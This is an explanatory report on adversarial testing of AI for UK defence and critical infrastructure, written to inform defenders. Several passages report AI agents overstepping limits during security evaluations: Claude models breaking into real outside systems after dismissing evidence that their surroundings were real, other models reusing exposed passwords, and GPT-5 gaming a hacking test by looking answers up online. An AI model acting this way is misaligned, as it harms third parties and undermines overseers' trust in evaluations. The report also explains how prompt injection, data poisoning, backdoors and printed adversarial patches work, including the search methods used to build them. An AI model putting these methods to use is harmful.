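# Adversarial AI assurance for UK defence and critical national infrastructure: how commercial providers protect operators

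## What is adversarial AI assurance, and who are its customers?

Adversarial AI assurance is testing an artificial intelligence (AI) system by attacking it, to judge how far its users can rely on it. The tester acts as an enemy or a criminal would, tries to make the system fail, and reports which attempts worked and under what conditions. In the UK, commercial firms sell this work to the armed forces and to companies that run essential services such as electricity, water, transport and banking. These customers are operators, meaning organisations that run an AI system in live use and bear the consequences if it fails.

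### A vehicle detector and a printed pattern

Armed forces and traffic planners use software that finds vehicles in aerial images. In *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, Woo and Lee (2026) tried to fool one such detector, YOLOv3, a widely used but ageing model that they had trained further on overhead pictures of cars. The model draws a box around each possible object and gives it a confidence score, and the software discards boxes that score too low. Woo and Lee used a computer to adjust the colours of a rectangular patch repeatedly, each time to lower the detector's highest score. Other terms in the calculation kept the colours printable and the pattern reasonably smooth.

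On unaltered pictures of a side street, the detector scored 56% on mean average precision, a standard measure that rewards finding objects and penalises false alarms. With the patch pasted digitally onto the car roofs, the score fell to 6%. A random pattern in the same place lowered it to 20%, so covering the roof caused much of the drop. The optimised pattern had a clearer effect on the detector's confidence, which it reduced by 73%, compared with 29% for the random one.

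Woo and Lee also printed the patch, at about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and filmed cars carrying it from the height of a ten-storey building and from a drone at 60 metres. The detector's average confidence dropped to between 20% and 75% of its level without the patch. Woo and Lee give no miss rate for these outdoor trials, and whether the system still reports a car depends on the operator's confidence threshold. Suppose the detector normally scores a car at 0.9 and the operator ignores anything under 0.5. At 20% of its normal score, the car gets 0.18 and is missed, while at 75% it gets about 0.68 and is still reported.

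The experiment tested only one detector and three cars, and it assumed an attacker with complete knowledge of the model's internals, which a real enemy may lack. The weakness itself is not in doubt, since *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector* (2021) demonstrated printed attacks on an aerial car detector five years earlier. British defence money has also funded the technique. In DASA's *Breaking AI to Make it Better*, a government case study from April 2025, the head of the testing firm Advai says that its patterns could make a drone "read a van as a tree", and that the firm can produce them without inside knowledge of the model. These are a supplier's claims about its own product in a promotional text, and the case study gives no miss rates either.

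The owner of this detector would have learned very little about the patch from a single accuracy figure. Accuracy is the share of cases that a system handles correctly when testers draw them from some everyday collection, and it carries over to new cases only as long as they resemble the old ones. Nobody in that collection was trying to hide, whereas an opponent searches for the one pattern, angle or phrase that works and then uses it every time. Even with a trial report showing 99% accuracy, a commander may not know whether the detector will find vehicles that an enemy has tried to conceal.

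Accuracy under attack is a more useful measure. It is the share of cases the system still gets right after an attacker has chosen the most damaging change from a stated set of permitted changes. The set matters as much as the percentage, because a score of 6% means little until the reader knows that the attacker had full access to the model and could cover a large part of the roof.

### The basic terms

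AI assurance means measuring, evaluating and communicating how far an AI system can be trusted for a stated use, a definition that follows the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025). *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) defines it more fully as checking whether a system does everything its makers promise and nothing it should not, whether it fits the deploying organisation's values and accepted ethical principles, and whether it is lawful and suitable for the setting. Much of this work, such as checking a recruitment tool for racial bias, does not involve an adversary.

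Adversarial AI assurance is the part of AI assurance that relies largely on evidence from deliberate attempts to make the system fail. DASA compares it to testing safety equipment, where the user needs to know the exact conditions of failure before trusting the item. The definition includes communication because finding a failure does not help the operator make a decision unless the tester can explain which missions or services it affects.

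Much of this work is third-party assurance, done by a body that neither built nor operates the system. The UK government estimated that the British AI assurance market had over 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of gross value added in 2024, but noted that third-party firms make up a relatively small part of it. Adversarial testing makes up an even smaller part.

A system's robustness is how well it maintains its performance under attack, unusual inputs or changed conditions. Its operational design domain (ODD) is the set of conditions in which its makers designed it to work acceptably and have shown that it does. When Woo and Lee added simulated rain, fog, snow and lighting changes to their detector's test pictures, its score fell from 56% to 34%, even without a patch. An operator can deal with that by limiting the ODD to clear daylight and keeping the detector out of service in fog.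 This restriction does little against an attacker, who can use a patch in clear daylight.

A penetration test is a search for exploitable weaknesses in a computer system or network. The customer and tester agree on a list of machines and a number of days, and the tester reports every weakness found within those limits. Red teaming is testing a system or an organisation by acting as a realistic attacker. A red team usually starts from a goal, such as "make the detector miss this lorry" or "reach the control room", and needs to find only one way to achieve it.

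### Three services that share a vocabulary

A supplier who offers "AI red teaming" may mean any of three quite different jobs.

| Service | What the tester attacks | What the customer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Testing an operator's AI | A trained model and the software around it, such as a vehicle detector or a chatbot | Which inputs make it fail, how reliably, and with how much effort |
| Simulating an attacker against a whole organisation | Staff, buildings, computers and networks together | Whether an intruder could reach a chosen goal, and whether the defenders would notice |
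| Using AI to find flaws in ordinary software | Conventional programs and networks, with AI as the tester's tool | A list of flaws to repair |

Strictly, adversarial AI assurance means testing an operator's AI. Simulated intrusions and AI-driven searches for software flaws are also relevant because the same customers buy them, often from the same firms, and because the three services share terminology, so a customer can easily buy one thinking it is another.

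Project Dromos shows how the confusion can arise. *AI uncovers 1,300 flaws in UK government cyber defences* (Chapman, 2026) reported in December that AI-powered testing had exposed more than 1,300 security vulnerabilities across 18 government departments. That figure concerns the departments' cyber security and does not show whether someone could mislead an AI system they use. A department could fix every flaw found and still run an image classifier that a sheet of printed paper defeats, because the paper exploits what the model has learned rather than a mistake in its code.

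The boundaries are less clear in practice. An intruder who gets into a company's network may be able to tamper with a model or its training data, and a test confined to the model's inputs would miss that route. An attacker may also use a chatbot with access to internal records as a way into the network. Before comparing quotations, an operator therefore needs to know which items each supplier proposes to attack and which it will exclude.

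### Defence customers

Typical military uses of AI include finding vehicles in drone or satellite pictures, steering uncrewed aircraft, and summarising large volumes of reports for planning staff. A missed vehicle can leave troops without warning, and a false identification can direct a weapon at civilians. If an enemy plants misleading text in the reports, the summary may carry it into the plan. The officials and industry figures whom Karner and colleagues interviewed spoke of compromised operations, loss of life and an irreversible loss of public trust. They also spoke of miscarriages of justice, since the study covers the police as well as the military and the intelligence agencies.

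These organisations need outside help to different degrees. According to Karner and colleagues, the intelligence agencies adopted AI early, when there was hardly an assurance market, so they built their own staff and still use external tools only for specialised tasks. The police, by contrast, gave the testing of live facial recognition to the National Physical Laboratory, which subcontracted a private company. One interviewee said the armed forces have "pockets of excellence", but others described their AI assurance as nascent or immature. Several said third-party services were "critical" because the forces lack the people and resources to do all the work themselves.

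That last judgement carries some weight because it came from public-sector interviewees, not from firms with something to sell. But the study rests on only 15 interviews, conducted between August and October 2025. It also found some reluctance among customers. One official said colleagues saw assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem", and as less valuable than delivering equipment. Existing demand comes partly from policy requirements and partly from a wish to check what AI vendors say about their own products.

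Demand is likely to grow as more systems come into use, which ministers are encouraging. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), issued with the Treasury and the Ministry of Defence on 2 December, announced the first two winners of a scheme to back British AI companies.

### Operators of critical national infrastructure

Critical national infrastructure (CNI) covers the facilities, systems and networks whose loss would seriously harm essential services or national security. Private companies run much of Britain's CNI, overseen by sector regulators. An electricity network operator may use AI to forecast demand and wind farm output. A water company may use it to detect leaks or unusual sensor readings, and a bank may use it to score each payment for fraud risk.

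Fraud detection is the clearest case of an AI system under constant attack, since criminals can probe it every day with real payments and learn from each refusal. Failure costs money, and when the bank tightens its rules in response, honest customers are locked out of their accounts. A water company whose model misses a manipulated sensor may learn of a fault from its customers. A badly wrong electricity forecast usually means buying expensive reserve power, and only in an extreme case cutting people off. The power cut of 9 August 2019 was unrelated to AI but gives an idea of that extreme. It disconnected about a million customers in England and Wales for less than an hour and disrupted the railways for much longer.

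The harm a failure can cause depends on how much the operator lets the AI do on its own. A forecast that an engineer reads and questions is a smaller risk than the same forecast fed directly into the control system. A tester who examines only the model will not see this difference, so testing has to begin with how the operator uses the model. Infrastructure operators also face a somewhat different mix of opponents than the military does, with criminals after money at least as prominent as hostile states.

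### The public bodies involved

Several government organisations pay for this work, set expectations for it or do the research behind it.

- The Ministry of Defence (MOD) is the department that runs the armed forces and buys their equipment.
- The Defence AI Centre, which belongs to the MOD, helps the forces adopt AI and is working out with the front-line commands how much assurance they should do themselves.
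- The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) is the MOD's own research agency, and worked with Advai on printed patches.
- The Defence and Security Accelerator (DASA) has funded companies to develop new ideas for defence and security, including Advai's work on attacking AI from 2020.
- The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, advises government, infrastructure operators and the public on cyber security.
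- The AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government research organisation that tests the most advanced AI models, and it has no powers to regulate them.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research, which the government announced in November 2024, brings together public bodies, universities and industry to study threats to and from AI.

In October, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described AISI as treading a delicate path while calls for regulation grew louder. The MOD is reorganising. EconoTimes' *UK Names Anthony Reeves to Lead National Armaments Innovation Area* reported the same month that the ministry had appointed its first Director General Innovation, who leads an area with about 4,800 experts and scientists.

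The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which produced the assurance roadmap, was in charge of AI policy until July 2026, when the new Prime Minister, Andy Burnham, abolished it. AI strategy, public sector AI adoption and AISI moved to the Cabinet Office (Cabinet Office, *Machinery of Government changes*, 2026). An AI Taskforce there, under Lord Vallance, now drives the overall strategy.

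The Cabinet Office is responsible for only part of the subject, however. Koopman (2026) reported in September, in *Government admits Burnham's Whitehall shake-up leaves tech policy in limbo*, that the business department took AI growth, investment and infrastructure, while cyber security went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. Ministers admitted at the time that a small number of policy areas had still not been assigned to a department. Infrastructure operators therefore now get AI policy and cyber security policy from different departments, although an attack on an operator's AI may well involve both. Older guidance and some current web pages still carry DSIT's name. On 30 November, for example, AISI published de Zoete and Burnikell's *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) on its website above a footer that placed the institute in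 the abolished department.

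## What threats do these services address?

An attacker can target a finished model by placing a printed patch in view of its camera. Attacks can also come earlier, during data collection and training, or later, through the model's answers and the tools it controls. Operators also hire testing firms because intruders now use AI to break into ordinary computers. The firms' tests often find failures that nobody caused deliberately.

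### How NIST sorts attacks on AI

The usual reference for these threats is the taxonomy of adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its March 2025 edition separates predictive AI, such as a vehicle detector or a demand forecast, from generative AI, such as a chatbot. It sorts attacks by the stage at which they occur and by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access. The attacker may want to make the system useless, make it wrong in a way that suits them, or extract secrets from it. For generative AI, NIST adds misuse, which means getting the system to produce something its owner forbids.

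NIST's main dividing line runs between training and live use. An operator who wants to know which door to guard needs a finer breakdown.

| Stage | What the attacker does | Usual name |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Plants false or mislabelled examples in the training material | Data poisoning |
| Training | Alters the model itself or hides a trigger in it | Model poisoning, backdoor |
| Supply chain | Corrupts a component that the operator obtains from outside | Supply-chain attack |
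| Input | Changes what a finished model sees or reads | Evasion, prompt injection |
| Output | Works out secrets from the answers, or changes them on their way to the user | Extraction, interception |
| Connected tools | Turns the system's own permissions against its operator | Agent hijacking |

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model's internals and can calculate which change to an input does the most damage. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Grey-box attacks fall in between, for instance when the attacker knows that a detector is a version of YOLO but not how its owner trained it.

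Black-box attackers can train a substitute model on similar data, design an attack using full knowledge of that substitute, and then try the attack on the real target. This often works because models trained on similar data tend to share weaknesses. A criminal who tries payments against a bank's fraud model is a black-box attacker, while an enemy who recovers a crashed drone with the detector still on board might become a white-box attacker.

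### Poisoned data and hidden triggers

Training adjusts a model's internal numbers until its outputs fit a large set of examples, so anyone who controls some of the examples has some control over the result. Crude poisoning of these examples makes the model worse at everything, which its owner will probably notice, while targeted poisoning affects only the cases the attacker cares about. In a hypothetical case, a water company retrains its leak detector every month on recent sensor readings. An intruder who lowers the pressure readings by a tiny amount each week could train the model to treat a slow loss of pressure as normal.

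In a backdoor attack, the attacker pairs a trigger with a wrong answer in the training data, and the model works normally until the trigger appears. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg demonstrated this in *BadNets* (2017) with a street-sign classifier that misread stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a particular sticker. The military equivalent would be a detector that misses any lorry with a certain mark on its roof, though no one has reported such a case.

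Such a trigger might look much like an adversarial patch, but it exploits a weakness that somebody planted in the model rather than one that training left by accident. An ordinary accuracy test will not find the backdoor, because the test pictures do not contain the trigger. A tester who attacks only the inputs may also miss it, because there is no obvious way to guess the trigger.

Attackers may not need to control much data. Souly, Rando and colleagues, including researchers from AISI and the AI company Anthropic, reported in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) that about 250 malicious documents could plant a backdoor in a language model. The number hardly changed across models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Their main trigger only made the model produce gibberish, and it is uncertain whether so few documents could cause a subtler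 or more harmful effect.

### What operators know about their AI supply chains

Most operators adapt a large model that somebody else has built, or rent access to one over the internet, rather than train their own from scratch. They combine it with free software from public collections. An attacker could get in through any of these components, and operators usually cannot inspect how their suppliers made them.

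The main British study is *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, which the innovation company Plexal and Oxford University's Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre published in March 2026 with support from the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). They surveyed 18 people from 13 organisations, then held a workshop in September 2025 with 17 people from ten organisations. Of the 18 people surveyed, 14 (78%) said their organisation had limited or partial visibility of its AI supply chain, and five (28%) said it had changed vendors because of problems with trust or compliance.

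That is weak evidence about critical national infrastructure. The survey covered finance and transport, but the study lists no energy or water companies. Lloyds Banking Group is the only obvious operator of an essential service among the organisations it names, and several of the others, such as Cisco and Fortinet, sell security products. The finding is plausible, but 78% is not a reliable estimate of the share of British infrastructure operators who cannot see into their AI supply chain.

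In their study, Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre divide the AI supply chain into five layers, from computer chips to the screens that staff use, and identify 11 "grey zones" where control or responsibility is unclear. One is outsourced labelling, where contractors tag the training data and errors are later hard to trace. Another is staff using AI tools that their employer has not approved. A third, which many infrastructure operators will recognise, is old devices at the edge of a network, such as remote sensors, which often run AI on hardware that no longer receives security updates.

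According to the study, an attacker can poison a model during fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a general model to a particular job. The model may already have passed its security checks by then, so a test report on the supplier's original model provides little information about the version an operator has adapted.

In a real supply-chain attack in December 2022, attackers put a malicious package called "torchtriton" on a public software index, where it imitated a component of PyTorch, a popular toolkit for building AI. It stole information from the computers of developers who installed it, but it did not corrupt a model. The study's other examples include the 2020 SolarWinds intrusion, in which hackers hid malicious code in an update to widely used network software. That was an ordinary software attack, which the study includes as a pattern that future attacks on AI may follow.

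### Misleading a finished model

An evasion attack alters a model's input without changing the model. A classifier in effect draws boundaries between categories, and an attacker with thousands of pixels or measurements to adjust can often find a small combined change that pushes an input across a boundary. Woo and Lee demonstrated such an attack with patches they printed for car roofs, and many other experiments have used altered road signs, spectacles and clothing.

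Banks face a simpler version of this attack on their live systems. Fraudsters with no knowledge of machine learning vary the amount, timing and payee until a payment goes through. In a hypothetical attack on an electricity network, an intruder might alter readings from several meters together so that each looks plausible but the forecast is badly wrong. The intruder would first need access to the meters or the data link.

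Prompt injection works because a language model receives its operator's instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. The model has no dependable way to tell which parts it should obey. In a direct attack, the user types the hostile instruction. In an indirect attack, someone hides it in a web page, email or document that the system will read later, and the user may never notice it. Military staff who use AI to summarise foreign news reports are exposed to indirect attacks. In a hypothetical case, an attacker could plant a sentence instructing the model to leave out any mention of a particular port, and the summary would still read normally.

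In June 2025 the security firm Aim Security disclosed EchoLeak, a flaw that exposed Microsoft 365 Copilot, an office product used by many public bodies and companies, to the technique. A single email could make Copilot send out internal information without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it knew of no affected customers, so this attack counts as demonstrated in research.

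### Stealing data or the model itself

Persistent attackers can also sometimes get a language model to repeat text it memorised during training. In *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2021) recovered hundreds of verbatim training passages from an early OpenAI model, some containing names and phone numbers. A model that the MOD had fine-tuned on classified reports might leak fragments of them to users without clearance, though there is no public example of this.

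Model extraction means copying a model by querying it and using its answers. Suppose a simple fraud model multiplies 20 facts about a payment by 20 weights, adds a constant and converts the total into a probability. If the system returns the exact probability, each query gives the attacker one equation in 21 unknowns, so 21 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method on commercial services in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016). The model is much harder to copy if the bank returns only "accepted" or "refused". A large neural network is even harder to copy, although an attacker can use its answers to train an imitation. A good copy lets a black-box attacker practise attacks in private.

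An intruder can also change a model's answers in transit without altering the model itself. Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre list this among the ways to attack the links between an AI system and outside services. The control room would receive false results, and laboratory tests of the model would not reveal the attack.

### Hijacking agents that can act

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a language model, that can act through other software, such as by sending messages, changing records or running programs. Prompt injection is more serious for agents because a successful attack leads to an action rather than just misleading text. The attacker does not need to steal a password because the agent already has access.

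In another hypothetical case, an electricity company's maintenance agent reads emails from contractors and issues work orders. A hidden instruction in one email could make it cancel an urgent repair or send a crew to the wrong substation. If the agent could also operate switches, the same email might cut off customers. A tester therefore needs the agent's list of permissions as well as the model. The Plexal and Oxford study similarly warns about connections with more access than they need.

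### How much is known about attacks on British systems

No published account identifies an AI system, in service with the UK armed forces or an infrastructure operator, that an attacker has demonstrably poisoned, hijacked or fooled with an adversarial patch. The three case studies in *Securing the AI Supply Chain* describe methods of attack but name no victim. Fraud comes closest to an exception, but banks publish few details of how criminals get past particular models.

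This silence is weak evidence that attacks are rare. The armed forces would have good reason to keep an incident secret, and a company would have commercial reasons. Some victims may not know they were attacked, since a detector that misses a lorry raises no alarm to investigate. In a May 2025 forecast to 2027, the NCSC judged that putting AI into infrastructure without sufficient security controls would "almost certainly" add to the risk. That is a judgement about exposure and does not count incidents. An operator who commissions a test today is mostly buying protection against attacks that researchers have shown to be possible.

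### Why a human check is only a partial safeguard

Defence officials often answer these worries by saying that a person will stay "in the loop" who can supervise, correct or overrule the system. This keeps somebody accountable and catches many mistakes. How well it protects against an attacker depends on what that person can see and how long they have to look.

An analyst who checks every vehicle that a detector reports will catch false alarms but miss a lorry hidden by a patch, because the software raised no alert. A planner who reads a summary that looks normal has no reason to open the source document containing the planted sentence. Somebody would have to check a sample of the material that the system passed over to catch such failures, which would use up some of the time the AI was supposed to save.

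Speed also limits human oversight. If a detector raises 2,000 alerts in an eight-hour shift, a single analyst working without a break has about 14 seconds for each. LASR's *Human-In-The-Loop (HITL), the sticking plaster for AI security in defence* (2025), a post by Stuart Nelson of Plexal, argues that oversight may not scale as systems begin to act by themselves, because people cannot respond fast enough. Nelson adds that AI often writes the explanations that users rely on, and these can hide the real reason for an output or a flaw in it. A reviewer who checks an output against the system's own explanation is not checking it independently.

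Nelson still calls human oversight necessary and thinks it works well for slower, low-risk work. The post is an opinion piece with no figures on how often reviewers catch errors, so it doesn't show how much protection a given oversight arrangement provides. An operator could measure this by including the reviewers in the test and counting how many planted failures they stop.

### Attacks carried out with AI

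The official warnings that make headlines mostly concern attackers who use AI against ordinary computers, rather than attacks on AI systems. In its annual review of 3 November 2026, the NCSC judged it "highly likely" that attackers would use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on UK critical national infrastructure by 2028. Ransomware locks an organisation's files or systems until it pays. Under the probability scale that British intelligence analysts use, "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%.

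Headlines about the judgement have omitted the words "highly likely". The headline of the NCSC's press release, *Cyber chief*, describes the UK as "facing" AI-powered attacks on infrastructure within two years. *NCSC warns UK will face AI-powered cyber attacks by 2028* (Chapman, 2026) also omits the qualifier from its headline, but keeps it in the text. The judgement is also narrower than it sounds, because a single ransomware attack that used such malware would fulfil it, whether or not anybody lost power or water.

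Accounts of a separate forecast from June also differ on how likely it is. ITPro's *Hostile states behind three-quarters of UK critical infrastructure attacks* quotes Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, as saying it was "highly likely" that attackers would use AI by 2028 against known weaknesses in old infrastructure technology. The summary in *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by RUSI, the defence think tank that hosted the speech, says "likely", which means about 55% to 75% on the official scale.

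Evidence of the forecast attacks has begun to appear. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported record numbers of software fixes but no comparable rise in attacks. In early November, officials still saw no matching increase in exploitation (Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Three weeks later, the NCSC said it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and used software originally designed for red teaming, together with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

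Officials do not entirely agree on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. Dave Chismon, an NCSC technology chief, argued in September that defenders cannot yet use AI as freely as attackers can, and expected attacks to grow as a result. The annual review says defenders keep the "structural advantage" because they own the network, can change it and can decide what counts as normal behaviour on it, but that they will keep this advantage only with investment and discipline. The two positions are compatible if Chismon is describing the next year or two and the review a longer period. However, an infrastructure operator with 20-year-old control equipment may be unable to change its network quickly enough to benefit.

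### The Zero Energy results

The strongest British evidence of what AI can do in an intrusion comes from a simulated network. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the AI Security Institute (AISI) on 1 December 2026, reports that two OpenAI models broke into Zero Energy, the hardest such network AISI had built, without human help. Zero Energy imitates the office network of a fictional firm that does sensitive commercial research, not that of a power company, despite its name.

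AISI built earlier networks with a deliberate weak route for the model to find. Zero Energy has stronger security controls and no planted route, and the institute consulted the NCSC on its design. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) gives the fullest account of the runs:

| Model | Result | Median cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Succeeded in 12 of 12 runs | About $168 |
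| GPT-6 Astra | Succeeded in all 11 completed runs; an unrelated fault stopped the twelfth | About $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July | Failed every time | None |

The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost an estimated $50. All twelve runs succeeded, but twelve is a small sample. If the runs were independent, a model that succeeds only 78% of the time would have about a 5% chance of the same result.

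The test conditions helped the models. AISI had switched off the safeguards that limit how much the public versions help with hacking. Zero Energy had automated security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the result cannot show whether the models would have escaped notice. A configuration mistake also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI intended. They had no passwords, but in effect they began as intruders with a foothold. AISI plans to test breaking in and moving around separately next time.

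It is harder to tell how other test conditions affected the results. The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users, so the models had less to search but also fewer ways in. They also had no internet access. AISI regards the results as a minimum, because a model that passes one test may be capable of more.

A year earlier, the NCSC judged in its forecast to 2027 that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were unlikely and that skilled people would have to stay involved. The Zero Energy result does not disprove this for live, defended networks, but it makes the forecast look cautious. *Securing the age of AI*, an article from BCS, the professional body for computing, says that AI is adding speed to attacks more than sophistication. AISI, by contrast, saw both Astra models carry out original security research, forming and testing hypotheses and building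 their own tools.

AISI also has a practice network called Cooling Tower for industrial control systems, the equipment that runs infrastructure operators' pumps, valves and switches. According to an earlier news report, *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts.

None of these models attacked another AI system. But an intruder inside an operator's network may be able to reach its AI models, training data and agents, so easier intrusion also facilitates several of the attacks on AI described earlier.

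### Failures without an attacker

AI systems also fail without an attacker. Fog, rain and poor light can take a detector outside its operational design domain, as in Woo and Lee's weather tests. A worn or dirty sensor adds noise. Drift happens more slowly, as the world changes and the training data no longer resembles it. A model trained on a town's electricity demand before thousands of heat pumps were installed will underestimate demand on cold evenings, and the error may grow for months before anyone questions the forecast.

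Agents can also overstep their limits unprompted. Martin reported that over the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords.

Adversarial tests often expose such weaknesses because the tester changes the inputs systematically and watches where performance falls. A tester who varies the angle and lighting to find where a patch works best will also find where the detector struggles without one. In live use, an attack and an ordinary fault may both first appear as a rise in missed vehicles, and an operator who has not kept the original images may be unable to tell which occurred.

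## How is an adversarial test carried out?

An adversarial test starts with an agreement about what the AI system is for. The tester measures how well the system performs, first in normal conditions, then in bad conditions, and finally under attack. The earlier measurements show how well the system worked before the attack, so the tester can tell how much damage the attack did. The test ends with a report, whose findings hold until somebody changes the system.

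### Agreeing the use, the failures and the attacker

In an invented example, an army unit plans to fly a small drone over a road and use a detector to mark vehicles in its pictures, so that an analyst can warn troops about approaching lorries. The unit and the tester first write down which failures would be unacceptable. The worst failure is a missed lorry, and the unit decides to rely on the detector only where it finds at least 85% of vehicles. A false alarm wastes a few seconds of the analyst's time, so the unit can tolerate a fair number. It would have to be much stricter about false alarms if the detector guided a weapon.

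They then agree what the imaginary attacker knows. Advai, the testing firm behind the printed patches that DASA funded, offers black-box assessments and several grades of white-box assessment. The more access the testers have, the better they can tailor the attack. White-box tests are harder to arrange, because the operator may have to persuade its own supplier to hand over the model, but they cover the case where an enemy obtains a copy.

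The attacker also needs a budget, a limit on what they may change and how often they may try. For a picture, the budget might be how much each pixel can change or the size of a patch, and for a chatbot it might be the number of messages. In the invented case, the attacker has full access to the detector and may put one printed patch of up to a square metre on each vehicle's roof. The two sides should agree on all this before the test, because a supplier who chooses the budget afterwards can make the same detector look strong or weak.

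### Rules and isolation

Written rules set out which systems the tester may touch, who can stop the test, and what happens to any data the tester obtains. Testers usually attack a copy of the system, because an attack on a bank's live fraud model, for instance, could block real customers or let thefts through.

The copy also needs to be isolated from outside systems, especially when the test involves AI agents that can act. In September 2026 Anthropic described four incidents in which its Claude models broke into outside organisations' real systems during hacking exercises. The models were told that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake in a partner's test environment had left the connection open. Anthropic also blamed the models' tendency to dismiss evidence that their surroundings were real, but it believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the isolation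 had worked.

Poor isolation can also spoil the results. NIST found three cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 solved a hacking exercise by looking up the answer online, so its score partly measured its ability to search the web.

### Normal performance and natural stress

The tester first runs the untouched system on examples that resemble its intended use but were not in its training data. The settings, including the confidence threshold, must match those used in service. The invented detector finds 940 of 1,000 vehicles (94%) in clear daylight.

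Testers next apply natural stresses, such as the camera noise, lighting changes, rotation and fog described in Advai's *Assurance of Computer Vision AI in the Security Industry*, a case study of object-detection testing. A model can handle these conditions badly because they may be rare where its developers collected their pictures.

Testers often simulate the weather. Woo and Lee, who attacked the aerial car detector with roof patches, made fog by laying translucent white circles over each picture and blurring the result. For rain, they drew streaks, blurred the picture and darkened it by 30%. Simulation is inexpensive, and the tester can apply it at exactly the same strength to every picture. However, real fog scatters light and thickens with distance, and painted haze reproduces these effects only crudely. A careful tester therefore checks some of the simulated results against real pictures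 taken in bad weather.

### Searching for an attack

An evasion attack is a kind of training in reverse. A model's loss is a number that measures how wrong its output is when the right answer is known. During training, a computer adjusts the model to push the loss down. During an attack, the model stays fixed and the computer adjusts the input to push the loss up. Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, give the standard form of this search, which in slightly simplified notation is:

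maximise L( f(x + δ), y ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here x is the original picture, y is the right answer, f is the model and L is the loss. The change to the picture is δ (delta), ‖δ‖ is the size of that change, and ε (epsilon) is the budget. A common measure of size is the largest change to any single pixel value. Jung and Szyller set ε at 8/255 for their main comparison, so each colour value, on a scale from 0 to 255, could change by at most eight, which most people would barely notice.

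Nobody can try every permitted change. Even the tiny pictures in Jung and Szyller's experiments, 32 pixels square, have 3,072 colour values. With white-box access, though, the tester can calculate the gradient, which shows for each value whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The computer then does the following:

1. It moves every value a small step in the harmful direction.
2. It trims any change that exceeds the budget.
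3. It recalculates the gradient for the altered picture and repeats.

Jung and Szyller used 20 such steps per picture, in a variant that steers the model towards a chosen answer. A black-box tester cannot calculate the gradient directly, so they have to estimate it from many queries or use the gradient of a substitute model.

### From a digital change to a printed patch

A patch can change the picture as much as the attacker likes, but only inside a small area. It also has to work when the attacker does not control the camera. A pattern that a computer has tuned to one picture tends to stop working once the drone turns or a cloud covers the sun. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced a widely used remedy, Expectation Over Transformation, which searches for a change that works on average across many viewing conditions. For a patch p, the search becomes:

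maximise the average of L( f( t(x, p) ), y ) over viewing conditions t

t(x, p) is the scene with the patch in place, as the camera would see it from a particular angle and distance and in a particular light. The tester chooses the range of conditions. At each step the computer draws some at random, calculates the gradient for each, and shifts the patch's colours in the direction that does the most harm on average. The budget is now the size of the patch and the set of colours a printer can produce.

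This averaging helps a patch work outdoors, but a tester who works only on screen can still misjudge which patch will work best there and warn the operator about the wrong one. Woo and Lee compared their roof patch with long printed strips laid on the ground around the car. On screen, the strips cut the detector's confidence by 86% and the roof patch cut it by 73%. Outdoors, with parked cars in direct sun on the side street, the roof patch cut confidence by 71% to 75%, while the strips cut it by only 25% to 57%.

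Even on screen, the ranking of attacks can depend on the measure. When Woo and Lee included simulated weather in the search, the resulting roof patch reduced the detector's confidence by only 54%. Yet the detector's mean average precision fell to 4%, slightly lower than the 6% with the original patch. Woo and Lee judged by confidence and concluded that simulated weather did not help the attacker. An operator who cares about missed vehicles might look at the precision figures and conclude that it helped slightly.

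### What robust accuracy measures

Testers summarise the damage with two measures that are easy to confuse. The attack success rate is the share of the model's originally correct answers that the attack turns into errors. Robust accuracy is the share of the whole test set that the model gets right under attack. Suppose the invented detector, which found 940 of 1,000 vehicles in clear daylight, finds only 310 of them with the tester's patches on their roofs. Its robust accuracy is 31%. The attack success rate is 67%, because the patches hid 630 of the 940 vehicles the detector had found before.

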